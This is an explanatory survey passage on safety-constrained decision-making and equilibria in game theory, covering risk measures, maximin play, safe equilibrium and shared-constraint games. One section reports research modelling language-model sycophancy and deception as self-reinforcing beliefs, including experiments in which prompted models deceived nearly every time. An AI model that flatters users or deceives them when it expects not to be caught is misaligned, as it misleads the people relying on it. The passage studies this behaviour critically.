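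*Finding equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) suggests this measure for safety-critical agents, for whom any chance of failure is unacceptable. In its example, a player chooses between a sure dollar and a 1-in-40 chance of winning $40. The two options have the same expected payoff, but an "extreme pessimist" takes the dollar however large the prize is. The entropic risk measure, −(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)], covers attitudes between judging by expected payoff and extreme pessimism. X is the payoff, E is the average, and a higher ρ gives bad outcomes more weight. At ρ = 1, the lottery is worth about 2.5 cents.

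Risk measures can also give some protection against mistaken beliefs. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) builds on a theorem that every "coherent" risk measure, including conditional value at risk, equals the lowest expected payoff over some set of beliefs around the agent's own. For conditional value at risk at 10%, the set contains every belief that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the agent thinks. At q = 0.95, the agent therefore evaluates Bold as if R had a probability of 50% instead of 5%. The set contains only the agent's own belief under the expected test and every possible belief under the worst-case test. An agent that wrongly puts R at 0.1% gets little protection from conditional value at risk at 10%, since ten times that probability is still only 1%.

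### What risk-averse players do to each other

In *Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint*, Bäuerle and Göll (2025) model investors who each maximise expected utility but must, with a chosen probability, end up with at least a given fraction of a rival's wealth. Most research on games between risk-averse players builds the risk measure into the payoff instead of imposing a separate constraint like this one.

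Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility start with 100 and 80. If the poorer one only has to reach 80% of the richer one's wealth, both invest as they would have without the requirement. If the poorer one must match the richer one's full wealth with a required probability, the theorem gives no equilibrium when that probability exceeds 0.8, because 80 cannot pay for it. Below 0.8, there are infinitely many equilibria. At 0.6, the poorer investor matches the richer one in 60% of market scenarios and in the rest has what an unconstrained investor starting with 50 would have. At 0.75, the 50 drops to 20.

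The stricter requirement thus makes failures rarer but much worse because, as before, the probabilistic test limits the probability of failure but not its severity. The equilibria all give the same expected utility but differ in the scenarios where the investor accepts failure. In the equilibrium with the highest average wealth, failures occur where securing a dollar costs the most, typically in a market crash.

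Slumbers, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making*, deal with the size of failures. Their players maximise expected reward minus γ times a measure of downside risk. Slumbers and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in finite games and that each player's equilibrium strategy has the lowest downside risk available for its expected return. They compared this equilibrium with an earlier concept that penalises variance. Over the same range of returns, their equilibrium had about 80% less downside risk in a synthetic game with 100 actions, 77% less in an asset market and 7% less in a game between firms choosing products.

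That comparison favours the new concept because the concept minimises the quantity being compared. The more useful finding is that reducing variance often made downside risk worse. This can happen in the example game with a threshold of 6, where Cautious has no variance but always misses by 1, while Middle at q = 0.9 varies but misses by only 0.2 on average. An agent that dislikes variance would choose Cautious despite its larger average shortfall.

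Small changes in a risk parameter can also change which equilibria exist. In one of Gangwani and Sinha's games, two players each choose between two actions. With probability 0.6 both earn 1 if they match, and with probability 0.4 both earn 1 if they differ. Each player values a choice at its average payoff minus the risk parameter γ times the average shortfall below that average, so matching is worth 0.6 − 0.24γ. A player who tosses a coin has an expected payoff of 0.5 in either case, so nothing is subtracted. Matching with certainty is therefore an equilibrium only up to a γ of about 0.42. Above that, at least one player chooses between the actions with equal probability, and both average 0.5 instead of 0.6.

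Greater caution can even worsen the outcome it is meant to guard against. In another of their games, only the first player's payoff is uncertain, with a good state and a bad state equally likely. This player gives weight γ to conditional value at risk, which depends on the worst α of outcomes. For any α below 0.5, those outcomes all lie in the bad state, so the exact value of α makes no difference. The equilibrium formulas then imply that as γ rises from 0 to 1, the first player keeps mixing its actions half and half, while the opponent moves away from the action that suits the first player. The first player's average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and its payoff in the bad state falls from 1/4 to 0.

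In a third experiment, players estimated the payoffs of a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma from only five samples. More risk aversion raised their average payoff on fresh data, though not steadily, and lowered their worst-case payoff.

A designer would like to check in advance whether a game has an equilibrium that keeps the agent above its floor. Brice and colleagues show how hard this can be in games where players and chance move a token through a graph until it reaches a final payoff. With the entropic measure, no algorithm can always decide whether there is an equilibrium in which each player's perceived payoff falls within a given range. If all players are extreme pessimists or extreme optimists, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but may take very long to find one. The extreme measures also require only a correct list of what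 can happen, not exact probabilities.

### Mistakes that experience does not correct

An agent that plays Bold because it believes q = 0.6 should eventually notice that R comes up nine times in ten. But if its model of the opponent cannot represent any q below 0.5, the closest it can get to the truth is q = 0.5, however much evidence it collects. At q = 0.5, Bold has an expected safety of exactly 4, which passes the test, and a higher expected reward than Middle. The agent therefore keeps playing Bold, with an actual safety payoff of 0.8.

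Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that several familiar failures of language models have this structure. They use a concept from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, called Berk-Nash rationalizability, which works as follows:

1. The agent has a fixed set of possible models of its environment, and the truth may not be among them.
2. Its actions generate data, and it adopts whichever of its models fits those data best.
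3. It plays a best response to that model, which generates new data.

The Berk-Nash rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that can't be justified by any belief the agent could learn from the remaining actions. An action is an equilibrium if the data from that action alone lead the agent to beliefs that justify it.

Their first application is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree, which users approve of with probability p_S, or be honest and correct them, which they approve of with probability p_H. The agent's model has one parameter, θ, and assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who tend to approve of both.

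Suppose users approve of honesty with probability p_H = 0.9 and of agreement with probability p_S = 0.6. An honest agent sees 90% approval, infers that agreeing would get 10%, and stays honest. A sycophantic agent sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and stays sycophantic. An agent with a correct model would choose honesty whenever p_H is greater than p_S. With this flawed model, honesty is the only rationalizable action if and only if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. If both are below 0.5, whichever action the agent takes looks worse than the other, so it keeps switching.

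The second application is deception. Honesty has a payoff of 10, successful deception 100, and getting caught -100, so deception has the higher expected payoff if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The true chance is above 0.45, but the agent's beliefs about it are restricted to some interval. If the whole interval lies below 0.45, deception is the only rationalizable action, however often the agent gets caught. If the whole interval lies above 0.45, honesty is the only rationalizable action. If the interval includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium but deception also remains rationalizable, since an agent that is always honest doesn't learn how risky deception is.

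These results follow from strong assumptions. The theory describes one agent in an environment that does not change, so no opponent adapts to it. It takes the flawed models as given rather than deriving them from how developers train language models. It shows that any behavior the agent settles into must be rationalizable, but not that every rationalizable action will occur. An agent that remembered being caught deceiving would have no reason to try again.

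Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy test, each model chose between agreeing and correcting 50 times in a row and could see its last ten choices and scores. The results largely matched the predicted regions: honesty where only honesty scored well, sycophancy where only agreement did, mixed results where both did, and frequent switching where neither did. But a model that repeated any choice that had just scored a point and switched after a failure would produce a similar pattern, so the match is weak evidence that the models hold the one-parameter belief.

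The deception test is even weaker evidence about deployed models, because the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompts. The "overconfident" agent was told that its risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It deceived nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The "pessimistic" agent almost never deceived, even at zero risk, but it was also told that safety was its highest priority, which is a goal rather than a belief. The experiment shows that models act on beliefs they are told to hold, but not that ordinary training gives them such beliefs or that the beliefs would resist evidence if it did.

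The paper proposes building agents that cannot form the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions, for example by putting a hard lower limit on the risk they can estimate. It presents this as making safety depend on the agent's beliefs and not on the size of rewards, but the critical risk of 0.45 depends on the rewards. If the reward for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would be 0.9, and an agent whose risk estimate could never fall below 0.5 might still deceive. A designer would have to raise the limit whenever the reward for deception rose. A worst-case floor on a separate safety payoff needs no such adjustment, because the test uses neither the agent's beliefs nor its rewards.

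## Guaranteed payoff against equilibrium payoff: Aumann's game and load balancing

An agent can apply a worst-case floor without any beliefs about its opponent, but the floor may reduce its reward. This reduction is easiest to measure when the floor applies to the agent's own payoff, because reward and safety payoff are then the same number. We can compare the most an agent can guarantee itself with what it would earn in a Nash equilibrium. In some well-known games the two are equal.

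### Aumann's game

The game theorist Robert Aumann published the standard example in 1985. These are the payoffs as Tennenholtz reports them, with the row player's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The best responses form a cycle, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Each player chooses each action half the time and earns 3 on average. But the row player's equilibrium strategy earns an average of 4 against Left and 2 against Right, so it guarantees an average of only 2.

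If the row player instead chooses Top with probability p, it earns 6 − 4p against Left and 4p against Right. These are equal at p = 3/4, which guarantees the row player its equilibrium payoff of 3 whatever the column player does. The column player can guarantee its own equilibrium payoff by choosing Left with probability 1/4.

With a floor τ on the row player's own payoff, both 6 − 4p and 4p must be at least τ, so p must lie between τ/4 and (6 − τ)/4 and cannot exceed 1. At τ = 1, the row player may choose Top with any probability from 0.25 to 1. The range is 0.5 to 1 at τ = 2 and 0.625 to 0.875 at τ = 2.5. At τ = 3, the only allowed probability is 0.75. Any τ above 2 excludes the equilibrium strategy.

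Losing that strategy does not lower the row player's payoff if the column player keeps to its equilibrium mix, because every row strategy then earns 3. If the column player knows about the floor, the row player can even gain, as in the small game worked through earlier. A τ above 2 forces the row player to choose Top with probability above one half, so the column player answers with Left. The row player then chooses Top as rarely as the floor allows and earns 6 − τ. At τ = 2.4, both players earn 3.6.

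Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, trace the debate over such games. John Harsanyi called them "unprofitable" and defended maximin as the rational choice. Aumann wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". But maximin play isn't stable here. If the row player chooses Top three times in four, the column player does best with Left, and the row player would then rather choose Bottom and earn 6. In a 2002 experiment by Morgan and Sefton, people in unprofitable games sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium, so an agent that counts on human opponents to play the equilibrium takes a risk.

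### Why the two payoffs can coincide

Tennenholtz proved that Aumann's game is one case of a general result about two-player games with two actions each. The game must be non-reducible, meaning that neither player has an action that does at least as well as the other against every opposing action and better against at least one. It must also be generic, meaning that a player's two actions never earn the same payoff against the same opposing action. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game mixes both actions, the payoff it guarantees equals that player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

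The reasoning is short:

1. A maximin strategy that mixes both actions must earn the same amount, v, against either reply. Otherwise the player could shift some probability and raise the lower of the two payoffs.
2. These games always have an equilibrium in which both players mix. There, the opponent's mix makes the player's two actions equally good, so every strategy earns the equilibrium payoff against it.
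3. Now let the maximin strategy meet the opponent's equilibrium mix. By step 1 it earns v, and by step 2 it earns the equilibrium payoff, so the two are equal.

If the player's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the guaranteed payoff and the equilibrium payoff both equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d), which doesn't depend on the opponent's payoffs. In Aumann's game this is −24/−8 = 3.

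The theorem matches the guaranteed payoff to the payoff of some Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one. Suppose two agents vote for a leader and get nothing if they disagree. If they agree, the first agent gets 4 under one leader and 2 under the other. The first agent can guarantee itself 4/3, which is also its payoff in the equilibrium where both agents randomise. But agreeing on either leader is also an equilibrium, and gives the first agent at least 2.

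When the maximin strategy is a single action, even this match can fail, as in Tennenholtz's counterexample:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Bottom guarantees the row player 50, and playing Top with any positive probability lowers that guarantee. In the only equilibrium, the row player's payoff is 52. Step 1 fails because Bottom yields 60 against Left and 50 against Right.

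The loss is smaller than it looks, though. Against the column player's equilibrium mix (Left one time in five), Bottom also earns 52. If the column player realises that the row player always chooses Bottom, it will switch to Left, and the row player will get 60. The row player gets 50 only if the column player chooses Right against its own interest, in which case the equilibrium strategy would have earned 45.

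### Load balancing

Tennenholtz's main application is a network with two lines. Each sender picks one, and a line's value falls as more senders use it. Suppose there are two senders. The fast line is worth 90 to a sender who has it alone, the slow line is worth 72, and sharing a line halves its value. In the mixed equilibrium, each sender uses the fast line two times in three and earns 60 on average. A sender can guarantee the same average by using the fast line four times in nine. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only 54 on average, because the other sender might always take the fast line.

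In two other equilibria, the senders take different lines and both earn more, one getting 90 and the other 72. Tennenholtz acknowledges that a mediator could steer repeated play towards higher payoffs than the guarantee, but he leaves mediators out of his analysis.

With many senders the guarantee no longer matches the equilibrium exactly, so Tennenholtz measures the gap. He calls a strategy *C-competitive* if, as the number of players grows, it guarantees at least 1/C of the lowest payoff the agent could get in any equilibrium. Let n be the number of senders. A line with k users pays each of them X/k if it is the fast one and αX/k if it is the slow one, where α is between 0.5 and 1. The ratio follows in four steps:

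1. In equilibrium, the senders spread out until both lines pay about the same. About n/(1 + α) of them use the fast line, and everyone earns about (1 + α)X/n.
2. The safe strategy uses the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line with probability 1/(1 + α).
3. If a fraction β of the others use the slow line, the safe strategy earns about αX/((1 + α)n) · [1/β + 1/(1 − β)]. The bracket is smallest when the others split evenly, where it equals 4.
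4. Dividing the equilibrium payoff by this guarantee gives (1 + α)²/(4α).

At α = 0.5 the ratio is 9/8, and it falls towards 1 as the lines become more alike. An agent can therefore guarantee at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff, and almost 99% of it at α = 0.8. A sender that always uses the fast line, as some do in the equilibrium, could get only 56% of its equilibrium payoff at α = 0.8 if everyone else uses that line too.

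If α is below 1/3, the agent does better using only the fast line, which guarantees X/n. The ratio is then 1 + α, so it is at most 4/3 for every α. For more than two lines, Tennenholtz's simplest bound is the average speed divided by the slowest. This bound can be far too high. With speeds of 1, 1 and 0.1, it is 7, but an agent that ignores the slow line and splits its choices evenly between the other two achieves a ratio of 1.05.

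Guarantees are weaker in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. With n bidders whose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder's equilibrium bid is (1 − 1/n) times their valuation. The same bid gives the best guarantee, but with many bidders it secures only about 1/e, or 37%, of the equilibrium payoff. Even this guarantee holds only if nobody bids more than their own valuation and the agent knows how valuations are distributed.

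Piliouras and colleagues found that equilibrium cost and guaranteed cost can match exactly in larger congestion games. Their agents choose among identical resources, and a resource with x users costs each of them x^d, where d is at least 1. In the equilibrium where every agent randomises over all resources, each agent's expected cost equals its min-max cost, the lowest cost it can guarantee against opponents who randomise independently and try to hurt it. With ten agents, two resources and d = 1, both costs are 5.5. Although the agents all want to avoid each other, this equilibrium leaves each one no better off than if the other nine were trying to hurt it. An even split would cost each agent 5.

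The match between the equilibrium cost and the guaranteed cost depends on opponents being unable to coordinate. At d = 2, the agent's expected cost in the randomised equilibrium is 32.5. If the other nine agents could agree to all use one resource chosen by a coin toss, the lowest expected cost the agent could guarantee would be 50.5.

Piliouras and colleagues also use the min-max cost to criticise a common test of efficiency, which accepts any outcome whose total cost is within a fixed multiple of the best possible total (2.5 for linear costs). If all ten agents choose the same resource, the total is 100 and the best possible is 50, so the outcome passes. But each agent has a cost of 10, when it could have limited its expected cost to 5.5 by tossing a coin. Passing the test is therefore little assurance that an agent with a floor on its own payoff will reach that floor.

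### Safe equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise between trusting the opponent completely and not trusting it at all. Each player is hostile with its own probability ε, doing whatever hurts the other most, and otherwise rationally plays a best response. A safe equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which both players behave this way. The designer of a single agent would normally set the agent's ε to 0 and the opponent's to a positive value. Setting both to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and setting the opponent's to 1 makes the agent play maximin.

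Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium exists for every finite game and every ε. For two players, the proof splits each player into a hostile player and a rational player, creating a four-player game. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, and the four strategies in that equilibrium combine into a safe equilibrium of the original game.

Finding a safe equilibrium is harder. Ganzfried proved that, as long as every ε is below 1, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD. These are search problems that always have a solution, but the known methods may have to follow a very long path to reach it. Computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every game. Ganzfried's proof takes a game and adds an action that is terrible for both players. Hostile players always use this action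 and rational players never do, so hostility only adds a fixed loss, and the rational players must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A fast method for finding safe equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

His exact method can still solve small games. It took an average of 0.7 seconds with two players and 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes with three players and five actions each.

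Chicken shows how ε works. Two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. The maximin strategy is to always swerve, which guarantees at least −1. On average, going straight does at least as well as swerving only if the other driver goes straight at most 10% of the time. The agent can therefore keep its equilibrium strategy if ε is at most 0.1, and it always swerves if ε is higher.

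The switch is abrupt, because the equilibrium strategy guarantees only −1.9 and no value of ε for the opponent produces a guarantee between −1.9 and −1. A floor of τ = −1.5 produces one by requiring the agent to swerve at least 94% of the time. A designer who cares about the size of the worst loss should set τ, while ε suits one who can estimate how often opponents misbehave.

In Ganzfried's second example, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect from an attacker.

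| Attacker's ε | How often the defender protects each target | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.314 (equilibrium play) | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| From 0.569 (maximin play) | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

Ganzfried uses the middle row to show that a safe equilibrium can differ from both extremes. But his payoffs also imply that the defender gains nothing here by playing this compromise, or any other strategy, instead of maximin, even though maximin may be too cautious in Chicken. In all three rows the defender mixes over every target, so it must be indifferent between them, which is possible only if its expected payoff is −0.96. The maximin strategy guarantees exactly this amount against any attacker.

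### What maximin costs when both players can gain

Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who treat every interaction as zero-sum, and so always play maximin, harm themselves in positive-sum games, where both sides can gain. Economists have often assumed that such people do harm themselves and that competition would eliminate this behaviour. A game in which each player has three actions is a counterexample if we consider only single actions.

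| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 3, 4 | 9, 2 |
| **B** | 4, 3 | 6, 6 | 8, 7 |
| **C** | 2, 9 | 7, 8 | 1, 1 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A and get 5 each. The maximin action is B, which guarantees 4, and two maximin players get 6 each. A player who expects the other to choose B does best by choosing C and gets 7, but the maximin player then gets 8.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that maximin play by both players can give each of them more than any equilibrium does, and that this still holds after small changes in the payoffs. Such games exist whenever one player has at least three actions and the other has at least two, but never when each has only two. The opposite ranking is just as robust and needs only two actions each.

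They also show that knowing the best responses is not enough to tell whether equilibrium or maximin play is better. Adding a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action does not change any best response or equilibrium, but it can change which strategy is maximin and how much that strategy earns. For any equilibrium, there is a set of bonuses that keeps its payoffs the same and makes maximin play at least as good for both players.

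To compare maximin with equilibrium play, Hargreaves Heap and Seven counted all 60,480 distinct symmetric games in which both players have three actions and rank the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium. Among these, maximin leads to the equilibrium outcome in 72.7% of games, to a worse outcome for both players in 23.4% and to a better one in 3.9%. Neither rule dominates the other, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven conclude, but when the outcomes differ, the equilibrium is better about six times as often as maximin. The games an AI agent actually faces are not a random sample of the games counted, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

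The economic examples are more useful because they explain the difference. In one, two countries divide their resources between weapons and production, and each country's share of the total output depends on its share of the weapons. In equilibrium, each spends half its resources on weapons. A maximin player prepares for a rival that spends everything on weapons, and the best reply to such a rival is to spend only 41%. Two maximin players therefore spend less on weapons and more on production, and each ends up 17% better off than in equilibrium.

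Caution can also destroy the gains. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and a firm earns q(1 − q − q′) when it produces q and its rival produces q′. A maximin firm assumes its rival will produce at full capacity.

| Capacity of each firm | Maximin output | Guaranteed profit | Profit if both play maximin | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
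| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |

At a capacity of 0.5, both firms produce slightly less and gain from the higher price. At a capacity of 1, each produces nothing because the other could flood the market. No sensible rival would produce that much, but the maximin rule gives the possibility full weight. How much profit maximin gives up therefore depends heavily on which actions the designer lists as possible for the opponent. The designer can raise profits without risk by removing actions the opponent cannot take, but the guarantee becomes false if a removed action is merely unlikely.

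### Trust and missed gains

The argument for maximin is that it requires little. The agent needs to know its own payoffs and what the others can do, but not what they want or how well they reason. In two-player games, it can find the strategy quickly with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The players also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games, players who each pick one of two equilibria at random average 1.75, although either could have guaranteed 2 by playing maximin.

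The case against playing maximin is clearest in the stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting hare is the maximin strategy, and two players who follow it earn half of what they would get by hunting stag together. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, so equilibrium reasoning alone does not lead the hunters to the better outcome either. They also need a reason to trust each other, which repeated play can provide.

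An agent whose floor is below the security level can take part of that risk. A hunter who goes for stag with probability p guarantees itself an average of 2 − p, and earns an average of 3 + p if its partner hunts stag. With a floor of τ = 1.5, it can hunt stag half the time. It then averages 3.5 if its partner hunts stag and 1.5 if its partner hunts hare, while a hunter who always goes for hare earns 3 and 2. Lowering the floor raises the average payoff only if the partner hunts stag more than half the time.

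## When every player has a safety constraint

In most of the games so far, only one player had a safety level. If every player has one, a player's move can change which actions are safe for the others. A car that brakes hard may leave the driver behind it with no safe option, however careful that driver is.

The worst-case test avoids this problem, since a strategy that passes it stays safe whatever the others choose. Each player then has a fixed safe set, and the usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists still works as long as none of these sets is empty. But on a busy road, no way of driving would pass the test. Players can instead meet their safety levels against only what the others actually do, but then each player's safe set depends on the others' choices.

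### Generalized games

Economists call a game of this kind a generalized game. Player i has its own safety payoff S_i and level τ_i, and its safe set against the others' play b is

Safe_i(b) = { m : S_i(m, b) ≥ τ_i }.

Examples in Bemporad (2025), in *NashOpt*, include traffic on shared roads, wireless systems that share bandwidth and energy producers that share transmission lines.

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player meets its required safety level and none can earn more by switching to another strategy in its own safe set. Any ordinary Nash equilibrium that meets everyone's level is also a constrained one, but a constrained equilibrium need not be an ordinary one. Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 1, each earns what it sends, and the total must not exceed 1. Both would send as much as they could without the limit, but under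 it every split that uses the full capacity is a constrained equilibrium, from half each to everything for one sender. The limit doesn't determine which split occurs, so if one sender claims the whole link first, a rival that obeys the limit gets nothing.

A designer might prefer an ordinary equilibrium that happens to satisfy everyone's safety limits, since no player could then gain by switching, even to an unsafe move. However, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such an equilibrium exists in energy games, where players gain and spend a stock of energy as they move.

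### Games without an equilibrium

In 1952 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a constrained equilibrium exists under three main conditions:

- As a player varies its own strategy, its reward changes smoothly enough to have no jumps and no separate peaks.
- Its safe set has no gaps, and does not change abruptly when the others change their play.
- Its safe set is never empty, whatever the others do.

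The last condition is the hardest to meet. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that a few players who break a safety limit may leave the rest with no permitted response.

Their counterexample shows what can go wrong without it. We can picture it as two robots passing each other in a corridor. Each chooses how much to slow down, x₁ or x₂, between 0 (full speed) and 1. Slowing down takes time, so robot 1's reward is −x₁ and robot 2's is −x₂. Each robot's safety depends only on how much the other slows down. Robot 1's safety constraint is x₂ ≥ 0.5, and robot 2's is x₁ ≥ 0.5.

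1. In an equilibrium both robots must be safe, so x₁ and x₂ must both be at least 0.5.
2. As long as x₂ is at least 0.5, robot 1 is safe at any speed. It can therefore reduce x₁ to 0, which raises its reward by at least 0.5.
3. Robot 2 can do the same, so no safe pair of speeds is stable.
4. Once robot 1 returns to full speed, robot 2 is below its safety level and nothing it does can change that.

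The game has no constrained equilibrium, even though all its payoffs are linear and many pairs of speeds are safe for both robots. Each robot respects its own limit but has no reason to protect the other.

Players can also fail to reach an equilibrium because one is more cautious than the other. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026) shows this with two players who claim shares of one resource. In one example, each player needs at least 0.3 of the resource, player 1 wants to leave 0.1 unused and player 2 wants to leave 0.2 unused. Claims of 0.4 and 0.3 would satisfy both, but player 1 would then gain by claiming more until only 0.1 is left. Player 2 can't restore its margin of 0.2 because it is already claiming the minimum it needs.

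Reulke and Touati's team propose a solution for such games. They replace each player's constraint with a penalty for violating it, find an equilibrium, and then raise the penalty without limit. The equilibria approach a limiting outcome, which exists under fairly general conditions. In the example, this outcome is 0.6 for player 1 and 0.3 for player 2, so the more cautious player gets its minimum but not its margin.

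A designer can use this method to see where play may end up, but it is a poor definition of safe play. For the two robots, it gives full speed for both, which leaves neither safe. It can even favour unsafe outcomes when safe equilibria exist. In another example from Reulke and colleagues, it yields a line of solutions, all but one of which violate player 1's constraint, and misses an equilibrium that is safe for both players.

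### Sharing the constraints

The robots do have an equilibrium if both must respect both limits. Robot 1 may then no longer reduce x₁ below 0.5, because that would endanger robot 2, and the two settle at 0.5 each. A theorem J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 covers this case. It guarantees an equilibrium if all players share the same constraints, each player's reward is concave in its own strategy, and the permitted combinations form a convex region, meaning that any mixture of two permitted combinations is also permitted.

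Many shared constraints don't produce a convex region. If two players' efforts x₁ and x₂ must satisfy x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15, for example, then (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are both permitted, but the point halfway between them is not. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium still exists under these conditions:

- All players share the constraints, and at least one combination satisfies them.
- Each reward and each constraint function is concave in every player's own strategy when the others stay fixed.
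- Wherever some constraints are only just met, each player can loosen all of those constraints at once by changing its own strategy.

Their theorem can apply even when some choices by the other players leave a player with no safe response. In one of their examples, the permitted region consists of two separate pieces, and a player who chooses exactly 0.5 leaves the other with no permitted reply.

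The proof can't use the usual fixed-point argument, which needs a convex region. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that each connected piece of the region can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving the region, which lets them apply a more general fixed-point theorem. They also have the players respond one after another, because simultaneous best responses could take them outside the region.

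The condition on loosening constraints is strict enough that the two robots fail it even when they share their limits, because robot 1 has no influence on whether x₂ reaches 0.5. They have an equilibrium only because sharing their limits allows Rosen's theorem to apply. Sharing also changes what each robot must do. Robot 1 previously had to keep only itself safe, but now it must also treat harm to robot 2 as a limit on its own actions.

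An equilibrium is of little use if the players cannot find it. Jordan and Kamgarpour give a learning method for potential games, in which a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as the reward of any player who changes strategy alone. In each round, every player takes a small step that increases

reward + η · Σ log(margin),

where the sum runs over the shared constraints and each margin is the distance to that constraint's limit. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the players away from the limit. They also take smaller steps when a margin is small. Every combination they try on the way is therefore safe, which is important if the learning takes place on real machines.

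The method needs at most on the order of 1/ε³ rounds to reach a point where no player can gain more than ε by a permitted change, compared with 1/ε² for a similar result without shared constraints. Making ε ten times smaller can multiply the number of rounds by a thousand instead of a hundred. In simulations, the method converged without breaking a limit in a two-player game with the constraint x₁x₂ ≤ 0.15 and in a routing game where five senders shared links with limited capacity.

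The guarantee holds only if the players start from a combination that meets every limit with room to spare. Finding one can be NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier), even with two players. The players must also know exactly how their rewards and the constraints respond to small changes, and they must all follow the method. An agent that meets strangers can't rely on any of these conditions being met.

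### Recommendations from a mediator

Players can often do better if a mediator coordinates them. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two drivers in a game of Chicken. They get 8 each if both yield and 0 each if both push ahead. If only one pushes ahead, that driver gets 10 and the other gets 3. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each driver averages 6.

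Suppose a mediator picks one of three combinations with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. The mediator tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to push ahead knows the other will yield. A driver told to yield expects the other to yield half the time, so yielding earns 5.5 on average and pushing ahead earns 5. Both drivers therefore follow the advice, and they each average 7. Game theorists call such a plan a correlated equilibrium.

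In a constrained correlated equilibrium, the plan must also meet the safety levels, and only safe deviations can make it unstable. A deviation is safe if the constraints still hold, on average, after the player makes it. Boufous and colleagues use constraints that all players share. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) requires the deviating player to meet only its own constraints. Under this second definition, a mediator can't help the two robots if each has its own limit, because returning to full speed is always a safe deviation.

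Because players ignore unsafe deviations, a badly drawn safety constraint can also stabilise bad outcomes. Boufous and colleagues give a version of Chicken with an artificial list of permitted strategy pairs. In one of its equilibria, both drivers push ahead a third of the time, and each averages 4.33. Either driver could prevent collisions and earn 4.67 by always yielding, but the list does not permit it.

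Without constraints, a mediator who tosses a coin to choose between two correlated equilibria always produces another correlated equilibrium. Constraints also remove this guarantee. The example below, adapted from Bernasconi and colleagues, shows why, using players who share a safety level of 0. Ann's reward is always 0, and each cell gives Bob's reward followed by the shared safety payoff.

| | Bob goes slowly | Bob goes fast |
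|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes fast** | 0 / 0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| **Ann goes slowly** | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

In one equilibrium, Ann always goes fast and Bob goes fast a third of the time. Average safety is exactly 0, the required level, so Bob cannot go fast more often. In another, both always go slowly, average safety is 1, and Bob gains nothing by speeding up. If the mediator tosses a coin to choose between these two plans, average safety is 0.5. Bob can then always go fast, which lowers average safety to the required 0 and raises his average reward from 1/6 to 1/2, so the combined plan is not an equilibrium.

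This matters for learning algorithms because many of them guarantee a result only for the average of everything they have played. Bernasconi and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm for constrained Markov games, where long-run costs over many states must stay under a limit, has this weakness.

### How hard these equilibria are to find

Computers can find ordinary correlated equilibria quickly, which is one of their main advantages over Nash equilibria. But in 2023 Bernasconi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a constrained correlated equilibrium whose value, such as the players' total reward, is within any fixed factor of the best.

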